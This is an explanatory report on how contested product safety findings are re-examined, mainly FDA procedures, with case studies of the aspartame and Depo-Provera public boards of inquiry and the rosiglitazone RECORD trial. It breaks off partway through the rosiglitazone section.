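# Independent review boards for contested product safety findings, and their use for frontier AI

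## Contested safety findings and the ways to re-examine them

A safety finding is a conclusion by an official or a developer that a product is, or is not, safe enough. Regulators make these findings about medicines, food additives, vehicles and nuclear plants. Governments have begun to make them about artificial intelligence too. In June 2026, the US government issued an order against Claude Fable 5, a model from the company Anthropic, based on a disputed finding. A safety finding becomes contested when somebody disputes its evidence or reasoning, formally or in public. A re-examination is a second look at a finding, whoever carries it out. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has written rules for most kinds of re-examination, so its procedures are a convenient guide to them.

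### What the parties disagree about

A safety finding consists of data, an inference drawn from them, and a judgement of how much risk is acceptable. In an invented example, the laboratory of a company that makes a plug-in insect repellent for bedrooms exposes 200 rats to the vapour for two years and keeps another 200 in clean air. Six of the exposed rats and two of the others develop liver tumours, and the regulator clears the repellent.

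An objector might dispute the data, claiming that the pathologist missed tumours in the exposed rats. Someone can check this by re-examining the slides. Or the objector might accept every count and dispute the inference. If the vapour had no effect, chance would still put six or more of the eight tumours among the exposed rats about one time in seven. The regulator treated the difference as noise, while the objector sees it as a warning, and a larger study would help resolve this. But even if both sides agreed that the vapour causes at most one extra cancer per million users, they could still disagree about whether fewer mosquito bites are worth that risk, and more rat studies would not settle that disagreement.

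Scientists can settle disputes about the data and what can be inferred from them, at least when the evidence is good enough. They have no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable, which in a democracy is up to the legislature or officials acting under its laws. In practice these questions overlap, because deciding how much evidence is enough to call a product safe is partly a decision about acceptable risk. When the FDA first assessed the sweetener aspartame, it asked whether there was a reasonable certainty of no harm, and deciding what was "reasonable" meant judging both the evidence and the acceptable risk.

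The FDA's hearing rules are meant to separate questions of fact from questions of policy and law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Formal Evidentiary Public Hearing*, a challenger gets a hearing only by showing a "genuine and substantial issue of fact". The FDA does not grant hearings on questions of policy or law, or on factual disputes that would not change the outcome.

Makers usually contest findings that block or restrict their products, and consumer groups usually contest clearances. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Initiation of administrative proceedings*, any interested person may petition the FDA to issue, amend or revoke a regulation. Agency staff also dissent, and both FDA employees and outsiders may ask a supervisor to review a decision. Sometimes the challenge comes from another agency that assessed the same product and reached a different conclusion.

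A safety finding can be wrong by clearing a harmful product or by blocking a safe one. With the same evidence, a stricter test clears fewer harmful products but blocks more safe ones, and only better evidence can reduce both errors. Makers mostly complain that safe products were blocked, and consumer groups that harmful ones were cleared, so a review procedure open to only one of these groups will tend to correct only one kind of error.

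### Five routes, from the nearest reviewer to the farthest

The most immediate way to re-examine a safety finding is to ask the decision-maker to reconsider it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative reconsideration of action*, an interested person has 30 days to petition the FDA Commissioner for reconsideration. The petition may not contain new information. It must show that the Commissioner overlooked or did not adequately consider something in the existing file, and anyone with new evidence must start again with a new petition. The Commissioner may reaffirm, modify or overrule the earlier decision, and the result is binding as the agency's own decision.

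An appeal up the chain of command is closely related to reconsideration. Golden (2020), in *Formal Dispute Resolution and the Food and Drug Administration*, notes that appeals within agencies get little discussion compared with appeals against them. According to the FDA's staff guide *Requests for Review Under 21 CFR § 10.75* (2016), the Commissioner's office may decline to hear such an appeal. It aims to say within 60 days whether it will hear the case and to decide within 180, though it may extend the 180-day target. An official who was significantly involved in the disputed decision should consult colleagues about handing the case to someone else. If the deciding official wants scientific help, the experts come from inside the agency.

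An advisory committee is a panel of specialists, mostly from outside the agency, whom the agency consults. The FDA's *Administrative Practices and Procedures; Internal Review of Decisions* (1998) confirmed that sponsors, applicants and manufacturers of drugs or devices may ask for such a panel to review a scientific controversy, but it did not list consumer groups. The committee works from what the agency and the company give it, and the agency is usually free to decline its advice. However, if the people entitled to a formal hearing choose a committee instead and the Commissioner agrees, the committee's conclusion counts as an initial decision, which becomes final unless a participant appeals or the Commissioner takes up the case.

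A review board is a small group of people who did not make the finding but must judge it and give reasons. The FDA's version is the public board of inquiry, in which outside scientists, instead of a judge, hear a dispute over a product, as they did with aspartame. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Hearing Before a Public Board of Inquiry*, the FDA centre responsible for the product and the other parties each nominate five people. The Commissioner normally picks one member from the lists on the centre's side, one from the opponents' lists, and a chairman from any source. The maker's list counts as being on the centre's side if the FDA had granted the maker's petition. Current FDA employees may sit on the board only if all parties agree.

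Before the first hearing, each participant must hand over the relevant factual documents in its files, favourable or not. The board proceeds "as a scientific inquiry rather than a legal trial". The rules of evidence do not apply, and the members ask most of the questions themselves. They may accept new information until they close the record. Afterwards they vote and publish a reasoned decision, to which any member may attach a dissent. The board's decision is also an initial decision, and participants have 60 days to appeal it. On appeal, the Commissioner has all the powers the board had.

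A second agency or a scientific academy is outside the first agency's chain of command. Its own officials or panel decide, its mandate sets what they may examine, and they may be able to run their own tests. Their conclusion usually does not bind the first agency. For aspartame, the FDA set an acceptable daily intake of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in 1983, two years after a joint expert committee of two United Nations bodies had set 40, and neither had to change its figure. Academies can also intervene while an agency is still deciding. In September 2025, the US National Academies filed a review of the evidence on greenhouse gases as a comment on a proposal by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to withdraw its 2009 finding that those gases endanger health. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted* (2025),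 courts expect an agency to answer comments that raise substantial problems, though the agency need not agree with them.

A court is the most distant reviewer and usually the last, because *Court review of final administrative action; exhaustion of administrative remedies* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires a challenger to exhaust the agency's own remedies first. Generalist judges decide the case, normally on the agency's own record. Their ruling binds the agency but does not certify the product as safe or unsafe. If the agency loses, it must usually reconsider its decision or explain it better.

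### What the reviewer may reopen, and who loses a tie

Reviews differ in how much weight the reviewer gives the first decision and in what evidence the reviewer may see. In a fresh, or *de novo*, review, the reviewer decides the question without deferring to the first decision. In a review on the record, the reviewer sees only the evidence that the first decision-maker had. A review can be both at once. For example, a Commissioner who reviews a public board's decision may replace its conclusion but must work from the record that the board compiled. A court also works from the existing record, but it defers to the first decision. A second agency that runs its own tests neither defers to the first decision nor limits itself to the earlier evidence.

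The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. In an FDA hearing on the safety of a drug, device, food additive or colour additive, the Code of Federal Regulations places the burden on whoever contends that the product is safe, even when the FDA proposes to withdraw an approval it gave years before. For most other subjects, the burden lies with whoever proposes the rule or change. Under the safety rule, a reviewer who cannot tell whether six tumours against two reflect harm or chance must rule against the repellent's maker. With the same rat data, the reviewer would have to leave the repellent on sale if the objector carried the burden, so a reversal on review does not necessarily mean that anyone misread the science.

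Disputes can take years, and an interim measure determines whether the product stays on sale, stays on sale with restrictions, or comes off the market in the meantime. The default varies. The FDA tells everyone who appeals to the Commissioner's office that the appeal does not suspend the decision. Proper objections to some regulations, including those on colour additives, do suspend the disputed parts. Otherwise, a party can petition for a stay under the Code of Federal Regulations, giving its grounds and the length of time it wants. The interim measure matters a good deal because delay does less harm to the side it favours.

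### Why courts defer on science

The leading American case, *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), concerns nuclear waste. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that waste in permanent storage would release nothing into the environment. The agency admitted that this assumption was uncertain, and an appeals court struck the rule down because it prevented the uncertainty from affecting any plant's licence. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It reasoned that the agency was making predictions in its own field at the frontiers of science, and that a court reviewing such predictions "must generally be at its most deferential". The justices asked only whether the agency had considered the relevant factors and rationally connected the facts to its choice, not whether they would have made the same choice.

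The case was easier than that language suggests, because no party seriously challenged the prediction itself and the zero was one line in a table that deliberately overstated other releases. The opinion calls the assumption a scientific determination and, two pages later, a policy judgement, so the court deferred to the agency's tolerance for risk as well as its science. Later courts have been at least as deferential. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program quotes a 2024 appeals decision that grants an "extreme degree of deference" to agencies' evaluation of scientific data.

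The usual justification for this deference is that agencies employ specialists who spend years on one kind of problem, and judges do not have that training. Some courts put more weight on procedure, because the agency has gathered comments and analysed them in public. This deference survived the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which ended *Chevron* deference, a different kind that applied to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

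Even when courts defer to an agency's expertise, they can set aside a decision that ignores an important aspect of the problem or runs counter to the evidence before the agency. The Harvard programme urges them to ask as well whether the agency still has the relevant experts and used them. Its example is the EPA's climate proposal, which relied mainly on a report by five outside scientists chosen by the Energy Department, while the EPA was shedding more than 3,700 staff, almost 23 per cent of its workforce. The programme is a critic of that proposal, and its questions are advice to judges, not settled law. They do draw on older rulings, including a 1984 appeals decision that expertise earns deference only when the agency exercises it.

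A court's approval under this standard is weak evidence about whether a product is safe. It means the judges found the agency's reasoning coherent, though they may have thought its conclusion was wrong.

### New people and new evidence

A review may be called independent in two senses. Independence of people means the reviewers did not make the finding and have no stake in defending it. Independence of evidence means the review uses observations that do not share the sources of error in the original ones.

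Suppose that three pathologists from another university reread the slides from the repellent study. They could catch tumours that the first pathologist missed, but the slides would not show that a faulty duct had leaked vapour into the clean-air room, making the two groups of rats look more alike than they should. If the maker's laboratory repeated the study with 400 new rats, the new evidence would help to rule out chance, but the same people would be running the study and the duct might leak again. An outside laboratory with its own rats and its own building would be independent of both the original people and the original evidence.

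Each kind of re-examination can be more or less independent of the original work. The international committee that set the stricter limit for aspartame in 1981 had a participant from the FDA, so its members were not all new to the question. If two laboratories use the same strain of rat, both sets of results may reflect traits peculiar to that strain.

Procedures can also prevent a challenger from getting a new reviewer and new evidence at the same time. In court, new people review the finding, but they can use only the existing evidence. In an appeal to the FDA Commissioner's office, the reviewer must also use only the existing file. If the challenger submits anything new, the FDA sends the matter back to the lower level of the agency for re-evaluation.

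## Aspartame and Depo-Provera: the FDA's public boards of inquiry

In an FDA public board of inquiry, three outside scientists take the place of a judge. The FDA has used this procedure in two well-documented cases. In 1980, a board heard objections to aspartame, a sweetener the FDA had cleared. In 1983, another heard a drug company's case for Depo-Provera, an injectable contraceptive the FDA had refused to approve. Both boards concluded that the maker had not shown its product was safe enough to sell, yet both products are on sale in the United States today. The Commissioner overruled the aspartame board within ten months, and the FDA approved Depo-Provera in 1992 on evidence the 1983 board had not seen.

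### How a dispute reaches a board

The rules for public boards of inquiry are in Part 13 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Commissioner may convene a board if that seems to be in the public interest. Someone with a right to a formal evidentiary hearing, where an administrative law judge presides and lawyers cross-examine the witnesses, can also waive that right and ask for a board instead. The dispute then goes to a board only if everyone with that right agrees and the Commissioner accepts the request.

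Objectors who accept a public board of inquiry instead of a formal evidentiary hearing get some say in choosing judges who can read a pathology report, but they give up most of the cross-examination.

A participant who disagrees with the board appeals to the Commissioner by filing "exceptions", which are written objections to particular parts of the decision. Other participants may reply before the Commissioner rules.

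### Two objectors and a suspect set of studies

According to the FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981), the company G. D. Searle petitioned in 1973 to sell aspartame, and the agency approved it in July 1974 for dry foods such as tabletop sweetener, breakfast cereal, chewing gum and powdered drinks. Two objectors asked for a hearing. John Olney, a psychiatrist at Washington University in St Louis, had studied the toxic effects on animals' brains of certain amino acids, including aspartic acid, which makes up about half of aspartame. James Turner, a lawyer, objected for himself and a consumer group called Label Inc. Both feared that aspartame might damage children's brains, causing mental retardation or hormonal disorders.

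The FDA thought the objectors had produced no evidence of harm, but it had to respond to their request, and in December 1974 it proposed a board. The objectors agreed in November 1975, on condition that its members be three qualified scientists from outside the agency. Searle promised not to sell aspartame in the meantime.

By then there were doubts about whether Searle's studies were reliable. FDA investigators had found problems in the company's animal studies of two drugs, Flagyl and Aldactone, including an incomplete report of tumours in animals given Aldactone. The Commissioner therefore appointed a task force in July 1975 to inspect 25 studies of seven Searle products, 11 of them studies of aspartame. *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987), a report by Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes these events and what the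 task force found. Searle's technicians had kept inconsistent records of the animals' condition and had departed from the written plans for the experiments. The task force thought the faults in some studies were so serious that it was "difficult, if not impossible" to draw conclusions about toxicity from them.

In December 1975, the FDA formally stayed the approval, replacing Searle's voluntary promise with a legal bar. Aspartame remained off the market until 1981, so the stay favoured the objectors for almost the whole dispute. The Justice Department opened a grand jury investigation based on the drug studies, but Searle was never indicted.

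### What the audit could check

The FDA chose 15 aspartame studies for a closer audit, including those on which the approval most depended. Its own team audited three. For the other twelve, the agency wanted reviewers independent of both itself and Searle, so it chose Universities Associated for Research and Education in Pathology (UAREP), a consortium of nine universities. Searle paid for the work under a contract that barred Searle and the FDA from influencing it. UAREP kept records of its communications with Searle and later gave them to the FDA.

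According to GAO, UAREP's pathologists diagnosed 39,000 tissue sections from 4,900 animals for the audit, without knowing which animals had received aspartame or what earlier pathologists had seen. They also had more than 21,000 pages of Searle's background records to compare with the 2,200 pages the company had submitted. Their report, which reached the FDA in December 1978, listed many minor discrepancies but few, if any, that would change the final figures by more than 5 per cent.

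The FDA's own team, which reviewed three studies, found more awkward problems. One study tested diketopiperazine (DKP), a breakdown product of aspartame. A photograph in an analyst's notebook showed DKP particles spread unevenly through a batch of feed, so the rats might have been able to eat around them. In two studies of birth defects, 329 examinations of fetuses had supposedly been done in two days, too many for one person.

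FDA scientists could not establish that the feed had been evenly mixed, but they noted that uterine polyps became more common as the dose of DKP rose, which suggested that the rats had eaten it. The Searle scientist who examined the fetuses estimated that he had examined about 30 a day, and the records did not show when he had done the work. The FDA concluded that none of these problems would significantly alter the studies' results.

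An audit of this kind can show whether a company accurately reported what was in its records and on its slides. It cannot recover observations that nobody made, and auditors have only limited ways to find out what the animals ate. The audit had new people examine old evidence, and the FDA decided in March 1979 that this was enough for the board to go ahead.

### The board and its three questions

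The question about brain tumours entered the dispute late. In 1978, while preparing for the hearing, Olney went through the FDA's files on aspartame and counted 12 brain tumours among 320 rats that had eaten the sweetener and none among 120 that had not. The Bureau of Foods, the part of the FDA responsible for additives, disagreed with his interpretation, but the Commissioner added the issue to the agenda.

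The board therefore had three questions to answer: whether aspartame, alone or with the flavouring glutamate, could damage the brain or disturb hormones; whether it might cause brain tumours in rats; and whether, given those answers, the FDA should allow it in food. According to GAO, the chairman, Walle Nauta, a neuroanatomist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came from the Bureau's list; Peter Lampert, a pathologist at the University of California, San Diego, from the objectors' list; and Vernon Young, a nutritional biochemist at MIT, from Searle's.

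Parties that wanted aspartame approved had nominated two of the three members, so the selection probably does not explain the board's decision against it. A better criticism might be that no member was a statistician, since the tumour question turned out to be largely statistical.

The board heard testimony from 30 January to 1 February 1980. Turner and Olney asked it to consider how well Searle had run the studies. The board declined, saying that UAREP and the FDA had already done this and that its own job was to interpret the data. Turner had some reason to feel misled, because the FDA's chief counsel had written to him in 1977 that he could raise the execution of the studies at the hearing.

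### Brain damage: a question about dose

The board issued its decision on 1 October 1980. It sided with Searle and the Bureau on brain damage, mainly because people would have to consume unrealistically large amounts of aspartame to be harmed.

Aspartame's other main component is phenylalanine, an amino acid found in ordinary protein. Sustained high levels of it in the blood can cause intellectual disability, as happens in untreated children with the inherited disorder phenylketonuria. The board put the danger level at 100 micromoles per decilitre of blood plasma, and at 50 for pregnant women because the placenta roughly doubles the concentration reaching the fetus. It assumed a very heavy consumer would take in 34 milligrams of aspartame per kilogram of body weight a day. When adults in Searle's studies took that amount at once, their phenylalanine rose from 6 to 11 micromoles per decilitre,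 which is normal after a meal. Reaching 50 took about six times as much aspartame, equivalent to 600 sweetener tablets or 24 litres of sweetened drink in one sitting.

For aspartic acid, the board used a danger level from infant mice, the most sensitive animals tested, and counted glutamate as well because the two acids do the same kind of damage. The danger level was also 100 micromoles, and adults who took the equivalent of 600 to 800 tablets reached only 7 micromoles.

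Olney wanted a further study of children consuming aspartame and glutamate together. Searle had tested the combination only in adults, and adding aspartame produced no statistically significant increase beyond the effect of glutamate alone. Infants given only aspartame handled it about as well as adults. The board and later the Commissioner considered this evidence sufficient. People with phenylketonuria still had to limit their phenylalanine, so the label would carry a warning for them.

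The board overstated the amount of phenylalanine in a four-ounce hamburger when it compared the hamburger with aspartame. Relying on a Searle witness, it used a figure of 4,000 milligrams, but the FDA later put the amount in a cooked hamburger at about 1,150 milligrams. The correction made aspartame look less trivial by comparison but did not affect the blood measurements, which were the stronger evidence.

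### Brain tumours: the evidence from rats

For tumours, the FDA did not recognise a safe dose in the same way, so Searle had to show with reasonable certainty that aspartame did not cause brain tumours at all. All parties accepted that the mouse studies showed no such effect, and nobody challenged the board's conclusion that the DKP study in rats was also negative. This left two rat studies of aspartame itself in dispute.

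In what GAO calls the two-year study, rats began eating aspartame at four weeks of age. The FDA gives these numbers of animals with brain tumours:

| Daily dose (grams per kilogram of body weight) | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 59 | 0 of 59 |
| 1 | 2 of 36 | 2 of 40 |
| 2 | 1 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| 4 | 4 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| 6–8 | 0 of 39 | 2 of 38 |

The board had three reasons for concern about this study. Almost 4 per cent of the treated rats had tumours, whereas the board believed that about 0.7 per cent of untreated rats of this strain developed them. It also saw signs that higher doses caused more tumours: 3.1 per cent of the rats on the two lower doses had them, compared with 4.3 per cent of those on the two higher doses. Finally, it noted that five rats with gliomas, a type of brain tumour, had died before the end of their second year, two of them at 8 and 16 weeks.

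In the lifetime study, by contrast, treated rats exposed from before birth had no more tumours than the controls. But 4 of the 115 controls (3.5 per cent) had tumours. The board called this rate "bizarre" because it was five times the rate it considered normal, and set the study aside.

The board said that the studies did not rule out that aspartame caused cancer and appeared to suggest that it might, at least at very large doses. Because Searle had the burden of proof, this was enough for the board to revoke the 1974 approval pending more animal tests.

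### Where the Commissioner disagreed

On the day of the board's decision, Searle sued to stop the Commissioner from delaying his own ruling, then agreed not to press the suit before June 1981. Searle, Olney, Turner and the Bureau all filed exceptions. On 18 July 1981, a new Commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, adopted the board's conclusions on brain damage, rejected its conclusion on tumours and approved aspartame.

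Hayes disagreed with the board mainly about how often untreated rats get brain tumours. The board had relied on four published studies, with rates of 0.09, 0.6, 0.7 and 3.2 per cent, and had given the last one little weight because it involved only 125 rats. Hayes thought the low figures were probably underestimates, because some researchers had examined fewer sections of each brain than Searle did, or had not said how many they examined, and a less thorough search finds fewer tumours. He preferred National Cancer Institute data on untreated rats from the same breeder, some of them housed at a laboratory that Searle had also used. Eight of those 368 rats (2.2 per cent) had brain tumours, compared with 7 of the 356 rats (2 per cent) in the combined control groups of Searle's three rat studies.

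Whether the number of tumours in the lifetime study's control group is suspicious depends on the background rate. If the true rate is 0.7 per cent, chance would produce four or more tumours among 115 control rats only about one time in a hundred, and it is reasonable to suspect that something went wrong. If the rate is 2 per cent, it would happen about one time in five. Hayes therefore saw no reason to discard the study. He compared the treated rats with their own controls and found no effect. The board had also overlooked one tumour in a treated rat, but counting it brought the two groups' tumour rates closer together.

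Hayes's strongest point was about the early deaths. He checked the records and found that the two rats had died at about 69 and 76 weeks. Nauta later accepted that the board was mistaken on this point.

Hayes also had a good case against the board's evidence of a dose effect. In order of dose, the four groups had four, one, five and two tumours. The numbers seem to rise only when the groups are combined in pairs, which gives five and seven. The Bureau had objected that analysts who regroup data after seeing them are more likely to find false patterns, and Hayes's advisers agreed that the board should not have combined the groups.

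But the standard statistical tests for a trend, which use all the doses separately, did not fully support Hayes either. Among females, the two tests gave probabilities of 0.04 and 0.02, low enough to raise what he called "obvious concern" in his decision. These results depended heavily on one rat in the highest-dose group, which died at 12 weeks of a medulloblastoma, a tumour that usually arises in embryonic tissue. Without that rat, the probabilities were 0.15 and 0.13. Hayes agreed with the Bureau that the tumour had probably started before the rat ate any aspartame.

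This is plausible biology, but excluding the one observation that makes a result significant is a reason for caution. Hayes also argued that no medulloblastomas had appeared in the lifetime study, where exposure began in the womb. That argument works only if the lifetime study is sound, which depends on the disputed background rate.

A cruder comparison pools all the rats in the two-year study. Tumours appeared in 12 of 313 treated rats and in 1 of 118 controls. If aspartame had no effect, and ignoring differences in how long the rats lived, the controls would have one tumour or none about one time in eleven. This is a weak hint of harm. Whether it should keep a product off the market depends on who bears the burden of proof and how much certainty the law requires.

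### Reasonable certainty, in whose mind?

FDA regulations define an additive as safe if there is "a reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that it is not harmful. Hayes accepted that Searle had the burden of proof. He also accepted that more testing might be necessary if the data fell into a "grey area", where they convincingly showed neither safety nor danger, and he noted that the FDA had taken this position on another sweetener, cyclamate. But he did not think that aspartame was in the grey area.

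A panel of seven FDA scientists and a department lawyer had reviewed the case for Hayes. GAO found that three of the five scientists who had worked on the tumour question did not believe the studies conclusively showed that aspartame caused no brain tumours. Hayes's published decision does not mention this disagreement.

The five disagreed about the lifetime study much as the board and the Bureau had. Two thought its control rate was within the normal range. Two others agreed that the study's own controls were the best comparison, but thought such a high rate cast doubt on the study's quality and that Searle should have done another to check the results. All five thought the medulloblastoma belonged in the statistical analysis, though two would then have discounted it on biological grounds.

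The panel's statisticians raised a problem that Hayes barely addressed in his decision. They calculated that Searle's studies had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent increase in the tumour rate but only a 27.9 per cent chance of detecting a 5 per cent increase. A study would have needed 320 animals of each sex in each dose group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the smaller increase, but the two-year study had only 40.

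Hayes answered the board's complaint that the lifetime study was too small by saying that its design was comparable to the Bureau's usual standard of 50 animals of each sex per group. Searle had therefore done roughly what the FDA asked of everyone, but that doesn't show that the study could have detected a small effect. Two of the scientists gave GAO a better defence. They believed that the large doses made up for the small number of animals, because the highest dose in the two-year study was 300 to 400 times the daily intake that the FDA then considered acceptable for people.

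Whether aspartame met the standard of "reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" in 1981 depends on how the phrase is read. If it requires broad agreement among the experts who examined the evidence, it is hard to see how aspartame passed. Hayes read it as a standard for him to apply after weighing the evidence and the objections. He told GAO in 1986 that if officials waited for unanimity, nothing would ever happen. On that reading the approval was defensible, particularly because some of the board's doubts rested on mistakes, but it let one official's judgement outweigh the doubts of the scientists he was supposed to consult.

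The rules barred the Commissioner and his panel from discussing the case privately with the Bureau's staff or anyone involved in the hearing. This kept the second review separate from the first, but it meant that the Bureau's scientists saw the panel's concerns only years later and had no chance to answer them before Hayes decided.

### The GAO's reports and the critics' case

In 1985, Senator Howard Metzenbaum asked the GAO to investigate the approval of aspartame. In July 1986, the GAO issued a briefing report on six former health department employees and their part in the approval. In its main report, issued in June 1987, the GAO concluded that the FDA had followed its required process and had responded properly to the faults in Searle's studies. It found no evidence that anyone had pressured Hayes to approve aspartame, and it made no recommendations.

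These conclusions are about procedure. The GAO said it lacked the expertise to judge the scientific issues or determine whether aspartame was safe. Its interviews are more informative about the science. Nauta still disagreed with Hayes about the medulloblastoma, but by 1986 he believed aspartame was not a carcinogen and saw no argument for withdrawing it. He also thought the board had been right to ask for more proof. Another board member said Searle's rebuttal had answered the board's questions. Of the three doubters on Hayes's panel, two said they would not have approved aspartame, and the third said he probably would have.

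The GAO also sent a questionnaire to 96 researchers and received 69 completed replies. Most respondents were generally confident that aspartame was safe, but twelve had major concerns and ten of the 69 thought it should come off the market. Twenty-eight named areas where they wanted more research. The GAO had found the researchers through FDA officials and files, a literature search and referrals, and it acknowledged that they might not be representative, so these figures should not be read as a poll of scientific opinion. NutraSweet, which had taken over aspartame from Searle, raised the same problem and did not let its own researchers take part.

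The critics' best argument is that nobody ran the experiment the board had asked for before aspartame went on sale. Researchers inside and outside the FDA told the GAO that new studies would be more useful than another look at Searle's. Yet the GAO found research under way in 1987 on every major area of concern in the survey except brain tumours. The FDA maintained that it had already established aspartame's safety, so further research would be useful but unnecessary.

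One new study had appeared by 1981, a preliminary report from the Japanese firm Ajinomoto on 860 rats of a different strain, which Searle submitted after the board's decision. One control rat and five rats across the four treated groups had brain tumours, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hayes cited the report as additional support but said his decision did not depend on it. Neither the board nor the other participants had commented on it, and the lawyer on his panel told the GAO that Hayes could not use it to support approval. The study used new animals, but Ajinomoto was Searle's business partner in aspartame, and the report arrived too late for anyone to examine it at the hearing.

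Turner's complaint about the conduct of the studies also had some merit. Hayes conceded that a study could be genuine and still be too badly run to mean anything, a possibility the board had not really examined. But he refused a new hearing. He said that UAREP had looked at many aspects of how Searle carried out its work, and that Turner had identified no defect serious enough to invalidate a study. The photograph of uneven feed, for instance, showed a sample prepared for stability testing, which was not necessarily what the rats had eaten. This was a fair answer to Turner's specific allegations, but it left outsiders to find specific faults in records that Searle had created.

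As a safeguard, Hayes required Searle to monitor how much aspartame people actually consumed and report it to the FDA, because the conclusion on brain damage depended on estimates of consumption.

### Depo-Provera: the maker as challenger

Depo-Provera is a synthetic hormone that prevents pregnancy for about three months after an injection. Nobody seriously doubted that it worked, and many other countries had approved it. In 1978 the FDA refused to approve it as a contraceptive because beagles given the drug had developed mammary tumours. The agency also doubted that American women needed it enough to justify the risk when other contraceptives were available. The manufacturer, Upjohn, contested the refusal, and the dispute went to a public board of inquiry.

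The roles were therefore reversed from the aspartame case. Upjohn, the maker, was challenging the FDA's refusal, and the drug stayed off the contraceptive market during the dispute. But Upjohn still had to prove safety, as Searle had.

The board, chaired by Judith Weisz, held its hearing in January 1983. The central question was how far the animal results applied to women. Besides the findings in beagles, the evidence included two monkeys that had developed cancer of the uterine lining on a high dose. Upjohn argued that beagles react unusually strongly to this type of hormone and that the monkeys' tumours came from a kind of cell that women do not have. It also pointed to years of use abroad.

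In October 1984, the board concluded that the evidence did not support general marketing in the United States. It would not dismiss the animal tumours as irrelevant to humans without good evidence, and it found the existing studies of women too weak to settle whether long-term use caused cancer. Upjohn's explanations might have been right, but that possibility did not meet the burden of proof.

Upjohn withdrew its application in 1986, and no Commissioner overruled the board. Better human evidence came a few years later from two studies, one in New Zealand and a larger one by the World Health Organization, that compared women with breast cancer to women without it. Neither found a clear overall increase in risk among users of the drug, although there were signs of higher risk in some younger or more recent users. The FDA approved Depo-Provera as a contraceptive in October 1992.

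The later approval does not show that the board was wrong in 1984, because the board had said that the human evidence was inadequate and the FDA approved the drug after that evidence improved. But for eight more years, American women who would have benefited from the drug could not get it as an approved contraceptive. A board that only asks whether the maker has proved its case does not have to weigh that loss against the risk of cancer.

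### Why the procedure fell out of use

Part 13 is still in force, but the FDA does not appear to have convened a third board. The reasons must partly be inferred from the two cases.

Neither board was quick. The aspartame board reached its decision almost six years after the FDA proposed it, although the audit accounts for much of the delay. By comparison, the backlog for a formal hearing before a judge was about six months in 1975. The Depo-Provera board met nearly five years after the FDA refused to approve the drug, and took another 21 months to report.

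Neither side had much reason to ask for another board. Manufacturers had seen two boards rule against the maker. They could instead seek an advisory committee, which usually meets for a day or two and does not require a new panel for each dispute. Consumer groups had seen the Commissioner reverse a board that agreed with them about aspartame. An objector who chooses a board gives up a formal hearing and may spend years on the case, and the head of the agency whose finding is in dispute still makes the final decision.

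## Rosiglitazone: judging a disputed drug trial's records again

Rosiglitazone is a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sells as Avandia. The FDA approved it in 1999, and by 2007 doctors and regulators were arguing about whether it caused heart attacks. The FDA referred the dispute to advisory committees instead of a public board of inquiry. In 2010 it ordered a readjudication of the drug's main safety trial, in which new judges classified the trial's recorded events, such as heart attacks and deaths, without knowing which treatment each patient had. They reached almost the same result as the original judges, and the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug.

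### The 2007 signal

In May 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic published a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier trials. Tanne reports in *Study indicates diabetes drug linked to cardiovascular death* that they combined 42 trials in which 15,560 patients had taken rosiglitazone and 12,283 had not. The odds of a heart attack were 43 per cent higher with the drug, an odds ratio of 1.43. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran from 1.03 to 1.98. For death from cardiovascular causes, the odds ratio was 1.64, with an interval from 0.98 to 2.74. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, so the result for heart attacks was barely statistically significant and the result for deaths fell just short of significance.

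Most of the trials were short and were not designed to count heart attacks. Nissen and Wolski had only summary results, not data on individual patients, so they could not analyse when the events happened. Many trials of this kind also have no events. A larger set of 54 rosiglitazone trials, described in *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*, includes 15 in which nobody had a major cardiovascular event and 21 in which events occurred in only one group. An analyst has to decide whether to leave such trials out or adjust their figures, and Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009) warned in *Rosiglitazone* that these choices can change the result substantially. The review *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant under some other methods, though every analysis still pointed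 towards harm.

In July 2007, an FDA advisory committee voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased cardiovascular risk. It then voted 22 to 1 that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks, as Good Morning America later reported. The drug stayed on sale with a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label.

### RECORD and its critics

A large trial of rosiglitazone's effects on the heart was already under way. European regulators had asked for a long-term study in 2000, and GSK paid for one called RECORD, which ran from 2001 to 2008. Investigators randomly assigned 4,447 patients to two groups. One group of 2,220 took rosiglitazone with either metformin or a sulfonylurea, the two standard types of diabetes pill, and the other 2,227 took metformin and a sulfonylurea together.

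RECORD was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it aimed to show that the drug was not worse than the alternative by more than a set margin, in this case 20 per cent. The main outcome was a cardiovascular death or a hospital admission for a cardiovascular cause. After an average of 5.5 years, the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in two groups, was 0.99 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.16), according to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*. The upper limit was below the permitted 1.20. The result for heart attacks alone was much less certain because there were only 120 of them.

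The trial was open-label, so patients and their doctors knew who was taking rosiglitazone. RECORD's organisers tried to address this by having a committee of specialists classify the events blind. Doctors at the trial sites reported deaths and hospital admissions, a contractor assembled the files and removed the treatment details, and two committee members reviewed each case independently. But people who could know the treatment had already decided what to report and what to put in the file.

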